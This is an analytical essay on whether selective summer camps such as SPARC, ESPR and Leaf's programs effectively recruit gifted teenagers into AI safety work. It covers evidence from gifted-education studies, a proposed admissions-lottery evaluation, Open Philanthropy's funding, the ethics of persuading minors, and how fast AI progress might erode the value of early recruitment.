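In a 35-year SMPY study, participants who had skipped grades, graduated early or accelerated in other ways were no worse off psychologically at about 50 than those who had not, according to Vanderbilt University's *Academic acceleration has no negative long-term effects on the psychological well-being* (2020). This is reassuring because parents often worry that a child who skips a grade will be lonely or lose confidence among older classmates.

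The finding makes it unlikely that acceleration, as American families and schools used it, did much lasting harm. But this comparison also wasn't randomized. Parents and teachers presumably kept some children who would have coped badly from skipping grades, so the finding doesn't mean that any bright child can safely skip two.

Students may still lose confidence temporarily. Wilson (2021), in *Reflections on Experiences at a Residential Science and Math High School*, surveyed alumni of a selective boarding school, some of whom had left more than 20 years before. They remembered thinking less of their academic ability while they were there, but this didn't seem to have affected their goals or later education. The survey had no comparison group, and alumni who left science because they were discouraged may have been less likely to respond. A camp should expect some students to be unhappy when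 they find they are no longer the strongest student in the group, and should have counselors ready to help.

### What a large sample can't fix

Research apprenticeships such as RSI have no published lottery comparable to MIT's. The largest relevant study, *Examining summer laboratory research apprenticeships for high school students* (Tai, Kong and colleagues, 2017), used data on 236,432 people to examine the connection between working in a laboratory during high school and later entering an MD/PhD program. MD/PhD programs train doctors who also do research, so entering one is a good sign of a serious interest in science.

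With so many people, chance is unlikely to explain any sizable difference, but a large sample doesn't make the two groups alike. A professor's daughter is more likely than a bus driver's daughter to hear about a laboratory placement at 16 and about MD/PhD programs at 21. If such advantages account for half of the difference between the groups, surveying more people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove that half.

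Dresser, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing STEM career interest*, show how this could mislead a recruiter. They surveyed 14,176 American college students. Those who had attended a STEM program for underrepresented minorities in high school had 2.4 times the odds of wanting a STEM career at the end of high school as those who had attended no STEM program. If half of the students who attended no program wanted a STEM career, that would mean 71 percent of those who attended the minority program did.

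In MIT's trial, by contrast, students who got places and students who didn't were equally likely to plan on a STEM major. The questions in the two studies differed somewhat, and the six-week and online programs raised the share of students who said that autumn that they wanted a STEM career. But the trial suggests that much of the difference in the survey arose because nearly all teenagers who apply to science programs are already interested in science.

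Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics (BEAM) works with students from low-income communities, starting with summer camps before seventh and eighth grade and continuing with advice and classes through college. According to the Art of Problem Solving Initiative, the charity that runs it, BEAM students were 1.4 times as likely to major in STEM as a comparison group. This is encouraging, and it is better evidence than a list of successful alumni, but its value depends on whether the comparison students were as keen and had parents as willing to send them to a math camp. Even if BEAM caused the whole difference, that would be the effect of up to ten years of support, so the effect of a single summer would still be unknown.

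### Students with few alternatives and students with many

A program's effect depends partly on what its students would have done otherwise. Suppose two sixteen-year-olds, Maria and Daniel, are equally talented. Maria's school has no calculus class, and without a camp she would spend the summer working in a shop. Daniel lives near a university, belongs to a math circle and has offers from two other camps. A camp may give Maria her first chance to meet a mathematician, but Daniel would have a good summer without it. A camp that admits only students like Daniel could therefore change very little, even if it teaches very well.

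Several findings fit this account. The clearest gains from Boston's exam schools were in English among Black and Hispanic students. The gifted program in Florida raised college enrollment among disadvantaged boys. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also cite research by Dale and Krueger on people who were accepted by the same colleges but attended different ones. Those who went to the more selective college did not earn more later, except possibly minority students and those who were the first in their families to go to college.

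In MIT's trial, students who did not receive subsidized school lunches gained more than those who did, especially in graduating from an elite college and earning STEM degrees. Cohodes and colleagues suggest that better-off students may worry less about college costs or find it easier to fit in. So the students who benefit most may be those who lack information but have enough money and support to act on it. But the subgroups were small, so another trial might not find the same pattern.

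The teenagers AI safety recruiters most want, such as olympiad medalists, tend to have many alternatives, so a camp probably adds little to what they achieve. Students with fewer alternatives may gain more, but they are harder to find and may need more than a few weeks of help. A camp might still change what students work on, but none of the studies above tested that, since MIT was encouraging students to enter fields they had already chosen.

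### A lottery that a camp could run

Any camp with far more good applicants than places could measure its own effect by filling some places by lottery. Suppose a camp has 60 places and 400 applicants. The staff read the applications as usual and agree that 20 students are outstanding and 220 are not ready. The other 160 could do well, but readers would disagree about which 40 to choose. The camp admits the 20 outstanding students and draws lots for the remaining 40 places. It admits as many students as before, and the average quality of the class hardly falls, because the readers couldn't reliably rank the 160.

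The camp then tracks all 160 students through college enrollment records, as MIT's trial did, so it doesn't rely on rejected teenagers to answer surveys. Unlike MIT, it should make sure every lottery group includes some students who get nothing, so that it can compare the other students with them directly.

The number of students it needs depends on the size of the effect it hopes to detect. If p is the share of students who reach some outcome without the camp and q is the share with it, the number needed in each of two equal groups is about:

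n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 7.85 comes from two common standards, a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect when there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If 40 percent of students would earn a doctorate without the camp and the camp raises this to 50 percent, then n is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or 385. The table shows how quickly n grows as the effect shrinks.

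| Share reaching the outcome | Students needed in each group | Summers needed at 40 lottery places a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 60% | 95 | 3 |
| 40% → 55% | 171 | 5 |
| 40% → 50% | 385 | 10 |
| 40% → 45% | 1,531 | 39 |

There are two ways to shorten the ten summers this would take. The camp can follow more of the students who lost the lottery, which costs little when the data come from enrollment records. With three such students for each one admitted, as in the example, the camp needs about 259 admitted students, or seven summers. Camps can also combine their results. Four camps that each drew lots for 40 places would need two summers.

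If 13 percent of students declined their places, as at MIT, a 10-point effect would be measured as 8.7 points, so the study would need more students, about 510 in each of two equal groups. That number would rise further if many students who lost one camp's lottery attended a similar camp. Camps with overlapping applicants should therefore agree to share attendance lists, with families' permission.

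The camp would also need about five years to learn whether attending changed students' choice of major, and more than ten before most doctorates were finished. The lottery would measure the effect only on the 160 students in the middle of the ranking, not on the 20 admitted outright. A camp that mainly hopes to help the next Terence Tao can't test that with a lottery, because there are too few such students and no director would knowingly reject one.

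A change in career direction should be easier to detect than a change in achievement, because so few students would enter AI safety anyway. If a camp raised the share from 5 to 15 percent, as in the hypothetical example at the start, detecting the effect would take only 138 students in each group, or four summers at one camp. The camp would have to survey both groups and try as hard to reach the students it turned away as the ones it admitted.

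A lukewarm evaluation may have helped to end the federal Young Scholars program, and a good result from an admissions lottery would have been a better defense than grateful letters from alumni. Directors may still dislike leaving places to chance, or fear that a lottery will show no effect. Rockefeller University is close to being able to run one, because its summer research program already tracks past applicants and received about 1,600 applications in 2026, far more than its laboratories could take.

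## How AI safety recruiters used the model in SPARC and ESPR

SPARC and its offshoot, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), kept the selective summer camp but changed its purpose. SPARC's founders and funders hoped both to teach very able teenagers and to influence what they would later work on. There is little public evidence that either camp influenced students' later work, and a British organization that compared participants in its own residential program with rejected applicants was disappointed by the results.

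### A shorter camp with more subjects

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Yan Zhang, Andrew Critch and Anna Salamon founded SPARC in 2012. According to Open Philanthropy, by 2016 Christiano and Steinhardt were doctoral students in computer science and AI, and Zhang taught mathematics at Berkeley. Critch and Salamon had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches people to notice and correct errors in their thinking. All but Salamon worked on SPARC as volunteers.

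Christiano's slide deck *SPARC* described a 12-day camp with 30 hours of class, plus labs and a lot of discussion. The classes covered mathematics and computer science, decision-making, and "the world outside." Christiano argued that the students were already very good at quantitative problems and would gain more by thinking as rigorously about other things, perhaps several years earlier than they otherwise would have.

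| | Ross and PROMYS | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 weeks | 10 to 14 days |
| Subject | Number theory | Mathematics, reasoning, AI and much else |
| Main evidence of ability | Proof problems solved at home | Awards and projects |
| Staff | Mathematicians and undergraduates, many of them former students | Researchers, engineers and traders, some of them former students |
| Fee in 2026 | $7,500 to $8,000 | None |

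Ross students spend about 90 hours in class over six weeks, three times as many as Christiano's students. SPARC relied more on conversation. In 2017 it made half its classes optional, and students still filled them, according to Davey. The founders thought conversations after class often mattered more than the classes, so they scheduled one-on-one time and group discussions.

AI was a modest part of the program. In 2016 and 2017 together, SPARC ran just over ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and threats to humanity's survival. By 2026, staff who had worked at AI safety training programs were teaching the AI safety classes, and a former Jane Street trader was teaching a class on markets, according to Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*. Guest speakers came from Anthropic, Stripe and Citadel.

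ESPR began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot for about 20 students. It moved to Britain and took its current name in 2017, then became independent of CFAR. A Prague nonprofit called FABRIC now runs ESPR and several other camps in Europe and Asia, according to the *FAQs* of one of those camps, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR). PAIR started in 2023 and takes about 30 people.

The current ESPR camp is much broader than the explicit focus on AI risk that Davey described. FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* lists game theory, cryptography, logic, styles of communication and cognitive science alongside AI. A student who mainly wants to study AI would choose PAIR.

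### Students whom the olympiads had already found

Christiano argued in his slides that organizers can identify high school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers. The link between olympiad scores and mathematical careers supports this, and SPARC relied heavily on olympiads. Davey reports that most of its students had won mathematics or computing contests. ESPR's past participants include International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists, according to EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*.

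SPARC asks for no grades, test scores or recommendation letters, according to Borderless' *Aperçu de SPARC Summer Program*. Applicants describe awards or projects they are proud of, and some have a short interview. This is a cheap way to select students because others have already paid to test thousands of teenagers through national contests, whereas Stanley had to build his own search.

A camp that relies on an existing talent search to find students also misses the students that the search misses, such as girls, who are underrepresented at the international olympiad. Free attendance helps poor students who have already won medals, but does little for those who never entered a competition. SPARC has tried to widen its intake by inviting excellent writers and original thinkers, and Zhang said this had worked well because they brought something the olympiad students lacked.

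Other recruiters can use the same lists of winners. *EA outreach to high school competitors* proposed talks and book giveaways at science, debate and philosophy contests, and predicted that about 5 percent of contestants would become interested. An ESPR instructor replied that very few people compete at this level, especially in Britain and the United States, so different groups could easily approach the same students too often.

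### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the two camps about $7.4 million through the grants below. Almost two-thirds of that was a single grant to ESPR in 2022.

| Year | Camp | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC pilot | $120,000 |
| 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 |
| 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 |
| 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 |
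| 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 |
| 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 |
| 2024 | SPARC | $180,000 |

The funder was open about wanting to influence students. In 2016 it was especially interested in making them more aware of AI risk and of effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*, which announced the 2017 grant, said the funder expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact." Open Philanthropy again mentioned effective altruism when it renewed SPARC's funding in 2018. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* expressed the hope that students would pursue ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

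Open Philanthropy also had a reason for the first grant that didn't depend on changing any student's career. It thought that several people who handled SPARC's logistics were doing important work elsewhere, and the money would let CFAR hire a manager to take over.

Open Philanthropy did not plan to find out whether SPARC changed its students' careers. Its five follow-up questions for the 2016 grant were about the new manager and corporate fundraising. For the EuroSPARC pilot, it planned to ask whether the students were good, whether they enjoyed the camp and whether the instructors considered it a success, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*, though in the same document it asked how many of CFAR's alumni had changed their career plans.

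Open Philanthropy announced that the 2022 grant to ESPR also paid for a London residency for alumni. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) describes the 2024 grant to SPARC as an "exit grant" but gives no reason for the exit. SPARC then turned to trading firms, which provided $120,000 for 2026. The camp costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run, or about $3,300 to $5,000 per student. Its organizers told Manifund they didn't want these firms to be their only sponsors.

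### The 2020 argument over high school recruitment

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that recruiters should approach teenagers much as successful university groups approach undergraduates. Those groups choose from thousands of able students and stay in touch with them for months. By 2020 many effective altruists had given up on recruiting in high schools because early attempts had failed. Shlegeris thought they had drawn the wrong lesson, because those attempts had given a few hours of talks or videos to students whom nobody had selected for ability or interest. He argued that the same approach would also fail with university students.

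Shlegeris cited SPARC and ESPR as the only comparable programs for high school students and said that a decent number of their alumni had gone on to work on important problems. Shlegeris also argued for starting early because teenagers have more free time, have fewer people competing for their attention, and can still choose a university course with a problem in mind. At a workshop Shlegeris had run, about two-thirds of a small group of committed newcomers said they first heard of effective altruism before they were 18.

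Many of these points came from Claire Zabel, who had investigated the 2019 grant to ESPR for Open Philanthropy. The argument may still be right, but it isn't an independent assessment of the camps.

Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about an earlier high school program, worried that students would lose interest during college. A student recruited at 17 is at least four years away from doing any useful work. If 15 percent of students dropped out of contact each year, only about half would remain after four years. Hurford also pointed out that good students like to please authority figures, so they may sound enthusiastic about ideas they don't hold strongly. An organizer who judged a camp by students' excitement on the last day would overestimate its effect.

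Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, agreed about drift and added that recruiters have little special advice to give teenagers, most of whom already know to go to a good university, study something quantitative and find internships. Todd considered advice about which problem to work on much more valuable, because some problems may be 100 times as important as others, but said people can act on it more easily when they are older. Todd accepted that an extra four years to think about that choice could be useful.

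The third objection was the lack of a track record. Todd could name many successful university groups but had seen no data from SPARC. Others in the discussion made very different guesses. One person couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the European Union who had attended these programs and now worked full-time on effective altruism, and suggested a success rate below 1 percent. Another had looked at similar programs and was excited about the careers of one participant in three, but admitted having had an incentive to be optimistic. These two were also counting different things, since many exciting careers have nothing to do with effective altruism.

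A defender of ESPR replied that the earliest European students had attended only four years before, when they were 16 to 19, so most were still studying. That reason no longer applies. SPARC has run for 15 summers with about 30 students each, or roughly 450 students. PROMYS has traced more than four times that many of its former students, so SPARC could trace its own.

Todd also used a 2019 survey of effective altruists to question whether younger recruits were better. The most engaged people had first heard of the movement at a median age of 22, and engagement was highest among those who got involved at 20. Todd at first read the data as showing that people who joined at 18 were no more engaged than those who joined at 40, but Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy found a mistake. In the corrected figures, people who joined at 17 were about as engaged as those who joined at 22 or 23. Joining early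 was therefore not associated with a large advantage or disadvantage, and the show of hands at Shlegeris's workshop was probably unrepresentative.

### A survey of people who stayed

Open Philanthropy ran its own survey in autumn 2020. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it was by invitation only and went mostly to people whom the funder or its advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. The 217 respondents had first heard of effective altruism or similar ideas at an average age of 20, and 9 percent had heard of them by 16. On average, respondents said the best age for them personally to hear of these ideas would have been 16.

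The second number is weaker evidence for camps such as SPARC than it seems, because people answered in their own words and Open Philanthropy converted the answers into numbers, recording "in high school" as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12. Three people said they should have heard at birth. Many of the others gave the sensible reason that they would have chosen a different subject at university.

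More seriously, the survey could reach only people who had stayed. Suppose 100 students would all have gone into AI safety if they had first heard about it at 20, but an organizer tells them at 16 instead. Forty are delighted and stay. Sixty find it preachy or frightening and never look at the subject again. Ten years later, a survey of AI safety researchers reaches only the 40, who say that 16 was an excellent age to hear about it. The organizer's decision looks like a success, even though the field lost 60 people because of it.

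Rose acknowledged that the survey mainly covered success stories and that people may remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were, but still thought the answers were meaningful evidence for high school outreach. Although the answers can't show how many teenagers outreach would have put off, they do show that some successful people would have welcomed it, which is a reason to try a program and measure the results.

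Only five respondents wished they had heard later. Three of them had first heard at 18 or younger, about 6 percent of the respondents who had heard that early. The people most likely to have regrets had probably left and didn't receive an invitation to the survey.

### Leaf's comparison with rejected applicants

Leaf, a British program for talented teenagers, did what SPARC's funder had not planned to do. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (Harris, 2024), by Leaf's managing director, describes the attempt. Leaf wants students aged about 15 to 18 to consider how they could help others before they choose degrees and careers. It started with residential programs.

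The first, in 2021, wrote to about 200 schools, received about 70 applications and accepted 16 students, all of whom came. The second, in 2022, seemed to change students' views on which problems matter most, but the students were less involved in the longer term than Jamie Harris had hoped. There were also some signs that the material had overwhelmed them.

In 2023 Leaf received 755 applications for a third residential program. To measure its effects, Harris and the researcher Michael Noetel compared accepted students with narrowly rejected ones three months later, adjusting for differences between the groups. Some outcomes had improved, but the gains seemed too small to justify the cost. Harris estimated that the program was only about a third as cost-effective as the one in 2022, even though Leaf had more experience and far more applicants, and he stopped planning residential programs.

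The follow-up came too early to observe careers, Harris published the conclusion without the detailed figures, and a different camp might do better. Still, the comparison is more informative than any survey of grateful alumni. The comparison counts against Shlegeris's argument because Leaf had selected its students and brought them together in person.

Leaf moved online, where teaching was far cheaper. A cohort in early 2024 cost about £40 for each student who completed a course at any level. Harris reported that most of the top participants said they had changed their career plans, but this time there was no comparison group. Leaf says that by summer 2025 it was teaching 367 students for five hours a week over five weeks. Those 25 hours are close to the 30 hours of class at Christiano's SPARC. A camp that costs at least $3,300 per student therefore has to justify most of its price by what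 happens outside class, such as friendships and late conversations.

In 2024, Leaf received 1,563 applications for courses on the mathematics of morality, history and the dangers of AI. The mathematics course attracted five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course. If each application was for one course, that is about 1,200 for mathematics, 240 for AI and 120 for history. Mathematics is a popular subject and a former student's video had just reached 100,000 views, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. But a recruiter who advertises only AI safety may miss many students who would come for mathematics.

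### Skills that employers can't find

AI safety employers mostly lack people who can supervise others or work without supervision. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to guide them, so organizations mainly hired people who needed little help. MATS trains junior researchers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of senior ones.

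Other employers said much the same. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that the main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work. Research managers are especially scarce, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), because the job needs management experience as well as some knowledge of the research. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organizations had the most trouble finding:

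- chiefs of staff
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who know about AI.

Mathematical talent isn't among these shortages. It may still be important, since employers may already have enough applicants who are good at mathematics. But SPARC and ESPR select for a talent that employers can already find, and a two-week camp can't give a seventeen-year-old ten years of management experience.

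The best match is with what MATS calls research taste, the ability to choose a promising question and decide how to tackle it. Most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. A future Fields medalist might have very good research taste, but an olympiad tests something narrower, because contestants solve problems that someone else has chosen and already solved.

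SPARC gives students practice in choosing for themselves. They have built a zip line that carried food between two buildings and what the organizers say was the largest origami dragon in the world. For projects like these, students have to pick a goal, find materials and persuade other people to help, which is closer to leading a project than doing another problem set would be. BlueDot's hiring managers would accept a few impressive projects in place of years of experience, though they presumably meant a different kind of project.

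FABRIC may also be well placed to find Europeans who know about AI, and perhaps Mandarin speakers through its Asian camps. Recruiters seeking people with policy experience would do better to look in governments than at olympiads.

### Teaching and persuading

At Ross, a student who doubts a statement can try to prove it or find a counterexample. A student whose instructor tells her that AI is the most important problem in the world has no proof to check. She has to weigh uncertain forecasts and moral arguments, and much of her evidence is that clever adults she admires seem convinced. Copying a math camp's timetable doesn't give students the same way to catch errors.

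SPARC's leaders have said they want to avoid pressuring students. Zhang told Davey that "we don't push the students to become EA," and the instructors encouraged students to use what they learned in any field. Someone in the 2020 discussion said that ESPR was not trying to maximize the number of students who joined the movement. But the proposal for SPARC's 2015 grant named AI safety research as a primary consideration in the camp's teaching about careers, and Open Philanthropy funded ESPR expecting it to direct students toward particular problems.

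Both accounts can be true, because an instructor can explain why she works on AI safety, answer objections and leave the student to decide. But a parent who read only Zhang's interview would have a different idea of the camp from one who read the grant documents. The fairest solution is to tell families, before they apply, who funds the camp and what the organizers hope students will consider. This would also make the camp easier to evaluate, because outsiders would know which outcome to look for.

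Leaf's application numbers suggest that openness has a drawback, since a course with AI in its name may attract fewer people. Those who do come may already be interested, so the camp has less chance to change their views. An organizer can still teach a broad program and state its aims on the application form. PAIR takes a reasonable version of this approach. When ESPR launched it, the stated aim was for alumni to think about AI independently and come up with their own research ideas. A student who decides after such a camp that the risks are exaggerated has still learned what the camp set out to teach.

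Supporters as well as critics worried about influencing impressionable teenagers. One person in the 2020 discussion had attended ESPR at 17 and believed that it had greatly increased the good they would do in life, but they found recruiting high school students more ethically questionable than recruiting undergraduates because teenagers are easier to influence. They also knew people who had had bad experiences at the camp. Another commenter replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so recruiters might as well share their own with care. Friends, teachers and television do influence teenagers, but they rarely make a deliberate, organized attempt to change what a teenager does with her life, and their influences usually conflict with one another.

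Shlegeris counted it as an advantage that younger people might be easier to convert because they have lower standards for whether a recruiter is knowledgeable or interesting. This is probably true, and it is the best reason for caution in the post. If a talk persuades sixteen-year-olds but not twenty-year-olds because the older students notice its weaknesses, the younger ones have been persuaded for the wrong reason. They may notice those weaknesses at twenty and leave, which is one way Hurford's drift could happen.

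Recruiters can also be wrong about what to recommend. In late 2021, a commenter in the discussion of outreach to contestants suggested showing them ambitious careers, with Alameda Research and FTX as a case study. Both companies collapsed within about a year. A student who had learned to question career recommendations would have been better off than one who accepted this recommendation.

Parents also have a stake in this. One commenter expected some to object publicly if their child came home with a new career plan or started giving away pocket money. Those parents would have a stronger claim to be heard than the parents of a graduate. It would take organizers little effort to invite parents to a session on what the camp teaches, and any who are reluctant to do so should consider why.

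Camps for minors also have to protect them from staff. In 2017 a person later accused of abuse helped at ESPR as a volunteer or contractor. CFAR admitted in 2019 that its mistakes in dealing with this person were "serious and preventable." PAIR now has staff trained in first aid and crisis intervention, and it meets minors at the airport. These measures are sensible but don't prevent a camp from hiring a dangerous adult. Unlike PROMYS, an independent camp in a country house also has no host university to check and train its staff.

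## How long early recruitment takes to pay off while AI advances

A sixteen-year-old who attends a camp in the summer of 2027 will probably finish a doctorate in about 2038. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026), when she will still be in high school. On the usual academic route, premise 5 (that the benefit arrives in time) holds only if AI progress is much slower than OpenAI plans. A research fellowship during college could have her doing useful work by 2031, but that may still be too late.

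### From a camp in 2027 to a doctorate in 2038

The table assumes that the student has two years of high school left when she attends the camp, then spends four years in college and five on a doctorate.

| Year | Age | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16 | Attends the camp |
| 2029 | 18 | Starts college |
| 2033 | 22 | Starts a doctorate |
| 2038 | 27 | Finishes the doctorate and begins independent research |
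| 2049 | 38 | Age at which SMPY counted its top group's jobs and patents |
| 2061 | 50 | Age at which SMPY last surveyed that group in detail |

Doctoral students often do useful research before they finish, so she might contribute something by 2035. She would finish in 2032 if she matched Terence Tao, who had his doctorate at 21, but nobody can plan a program around students that exceptional.

The evidence that early test scores predict achievement comes mostly from the last two rows. A recruiter can use it to estimate who is likely to be distinguished at 38 or 50, but not how much the same people could have done at 20.

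The doctorate may also change before she starts it. In September 2026, 24 mathematicians met to recommend changes to PhD programs because of AI, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026).

### A fellowship during college

To save time, she could do research before a doctorate or instead of one. Suppose she starts college in 2029 and wins a summer fellowship in AI safety research in 2031, when she is 20. That is four years after the camp instead of eleven.

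Undergraduates can do original research this quickly if someone finds them a suitable problem. A summer program at the University of Minnesota Duluth gives each student an unsolved problem, usually in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026) reports that in a typical year almost every student produces a paper for a respected journal. But the program has taken only 321 students since 1977. In 2026 its ten students had two directors, four advisors and 20 short-term visitors, which is more supervision than most AI safety fellowships could offer.

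A few students have gone straight into AI safety jobs. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work full-time at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Alice Blair, who feared that AI would kill her before she could graduate, left MIT and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Both cases come from Software Planet Group's *How to Survive in the Upcoming AI Era*, a company blog post that retells a Forbes article from August 2025. They show that college-age people can get such jobs, but not that hearing about AI safety at 16 would have helped.

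The same post quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, as saying that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, "every year you spend in college takes a year ..." This is a coherent reason for a twenty-year-old to have left college in 2025. It is of no use to our camp student, who finishes high school in June 2029 and would have a career of 18 months at most, even without college.

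The student, not the recruiter who encouraged her, also bears the risk of leaving college. If AI progress slows, she could be 30 without a degree. A summer fellowship or a year's leave gets her into research almost as soon and is much easier to reverse.

A twenty-year-old who has finished one fellowship is still a junior researcher, and the employers MATS interviewed said they had plenty of those.

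### What a yearly discount does to a young recruit

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Shlegeris put a number on the cost of waiting. High school students are on average four years younger than college students. If work loses 10 percent of its value for each year of delay, recruiting a student in the first year of high school instead of the first year of college keeps this much of the value:

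0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

This is the post's 66 percent figure. Shlegeris thought it plausible that recruiting high school students would cost 35 percent less, which would make up for the loss.

At 30 percent a year, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 percent. High school recruiting would then have to be 76 percent cheaper to break even. An online course like Leaf's, at about £40 a student, might be that much cheaper, but a residential camp that costs at least $3,300 a student probably wouldn't be.

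The discount rate mostly reflects the yearly chance that adding another human researcher will stop making a difference. That could happen because AI does the research, because companies and governments have already made the decisions that matter, or because a catastrophe has occurred. The rate can also account for early work being more valuable because other people build on it. At 10 percent, work loses half its value in about six and a half years. At 30 percent, it loses half in about two years. The higher rate is roughly right for someone who thinks there is an even chance that new researchers will no longer matter by the end of 2028.

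The rate doesn't include students who lose interest, so we have to account for them separately. If 15 percent drop out of contact each year, as in the earlier example, Shlegeris's 66 percent falls to 34 percent, and the 24 percent falls to 13 percent.

The next table applies both rates to four people a recruiter might approach in 2027. The starting dates are rough guesses. The percentages compare each person with an equally good researcher who starts immediately.

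| Recruit | Starts useful work | Value kept at 10% | Value kept at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher from another field | 2028 | 90% | 70% |
| Student partway through a doctorate | 2030 | 73% | 34% |
| Camp student who takes a college fellowship | 2031 | 66% | 24% |
| Camp student who finishes a doctorate first | 2038 | 31% | 2% |

A young recruit has more working years ahead, but the extra years add little if the value of work falls quickly over time. If each year of work is worth 10 percent less than the year before, a 40-year career is worth 24 percent more than a 15-year career that starts on the same day. If each year is worth 30 percent less, the extra 25 years add about half of 1 percent.

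Uncertainty about how fast the work loses value raises the expected value of younger recruits more than that of older ones. If annual losses of 10 percent and 30 percent are equally likely, the work will keep either 31 percent or 2 percent of its value after 11 years, for an average of 17 percent. That is nearly twice the 9 percent that would remain if the annual loss were 20 percent. Almost all of the 17 percent comes from the slower case. Anyone who recruits sixteen-year-olds and expects them to finish doctorates is therefore relying on slow AI progress, and should state that assumption.

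### AI in mathematics and research by late 2026

The past few months have strengthened the case for a high rate. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. A month later it released 722 mathematics papers by its models. The Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamented that every problem he was working on had been solved at once, according to *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI* (Tsingos, 2026).

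On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid.

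One reason to recruit olympiad medalists was that about half of recent Fields medalists had won olympiad medals. That reason is weaker now that AI can prove theorems no one had been able to prove.

Mathematics is only part of AI safety, so OpenAI's figures on its own research are more directly relevant. In September the company said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published more detail in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these OpenAI estimates of how often agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded without human help.

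| Task | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The true improvement was larger than the rise suggests if researchers assigned harder work as they came to trust the agents, and smaller if they learned which tasks to avoid.

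People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have in 2028 would also work under human supervision. So even if the company meets its target, people will still have research to do in April 2028, but they will do more supervising and less of the work that has traditionally trained new researchers.

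### Proving, checking and choosing problems

The Duluth program ran a useful test of whether AI has made young mathematical talent less scarce. About a month before the 2026 students arrived, the staff gave 20 problems they were considering for the summer to ChatGPT 5.4 Pro. With little more prompting than an occasional "keep trying," it settled eight. Many of the solutions would have made excellent undergraduate or even doctoral papers if people had found them.

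A talented twenty-year-old would have spent nine weeks on these problems. AI therefore does part of what made such people valuable, and stronger models have come out since the test. The staff replaced the eight problems with harder ones. Slow progress frustrated some students, but many solved difficult problems with little or no help from AI. Defant and colleagues, who saw the work, conclude that there is still "plenty of room for human creativity and ingenuity," though they were proud of their students and may be generous.

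The usual reply, that people will have to check what AI produces, is only partly convincing for mathematics. Proof checkers have verified the 17 million lines of Lean, so nobody needs to read them. A mathematician does have to confirm that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis rather than something similar, but that is a much shorter job.

AI safety rarely has a precise statement to prove. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but nobody has an agreed formal definition of a model that won't deceive its users, so a flawless proof about such a model could turn out to be about the wrong property. Finding a good definition takes both mathematical skill and an understanding of how AI systems fail. The need for such definitions is probably the best remaining argument for recruiting mathematicians into AI safety, and it favors people who can choose and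 frame problems over those who solve them quickly.

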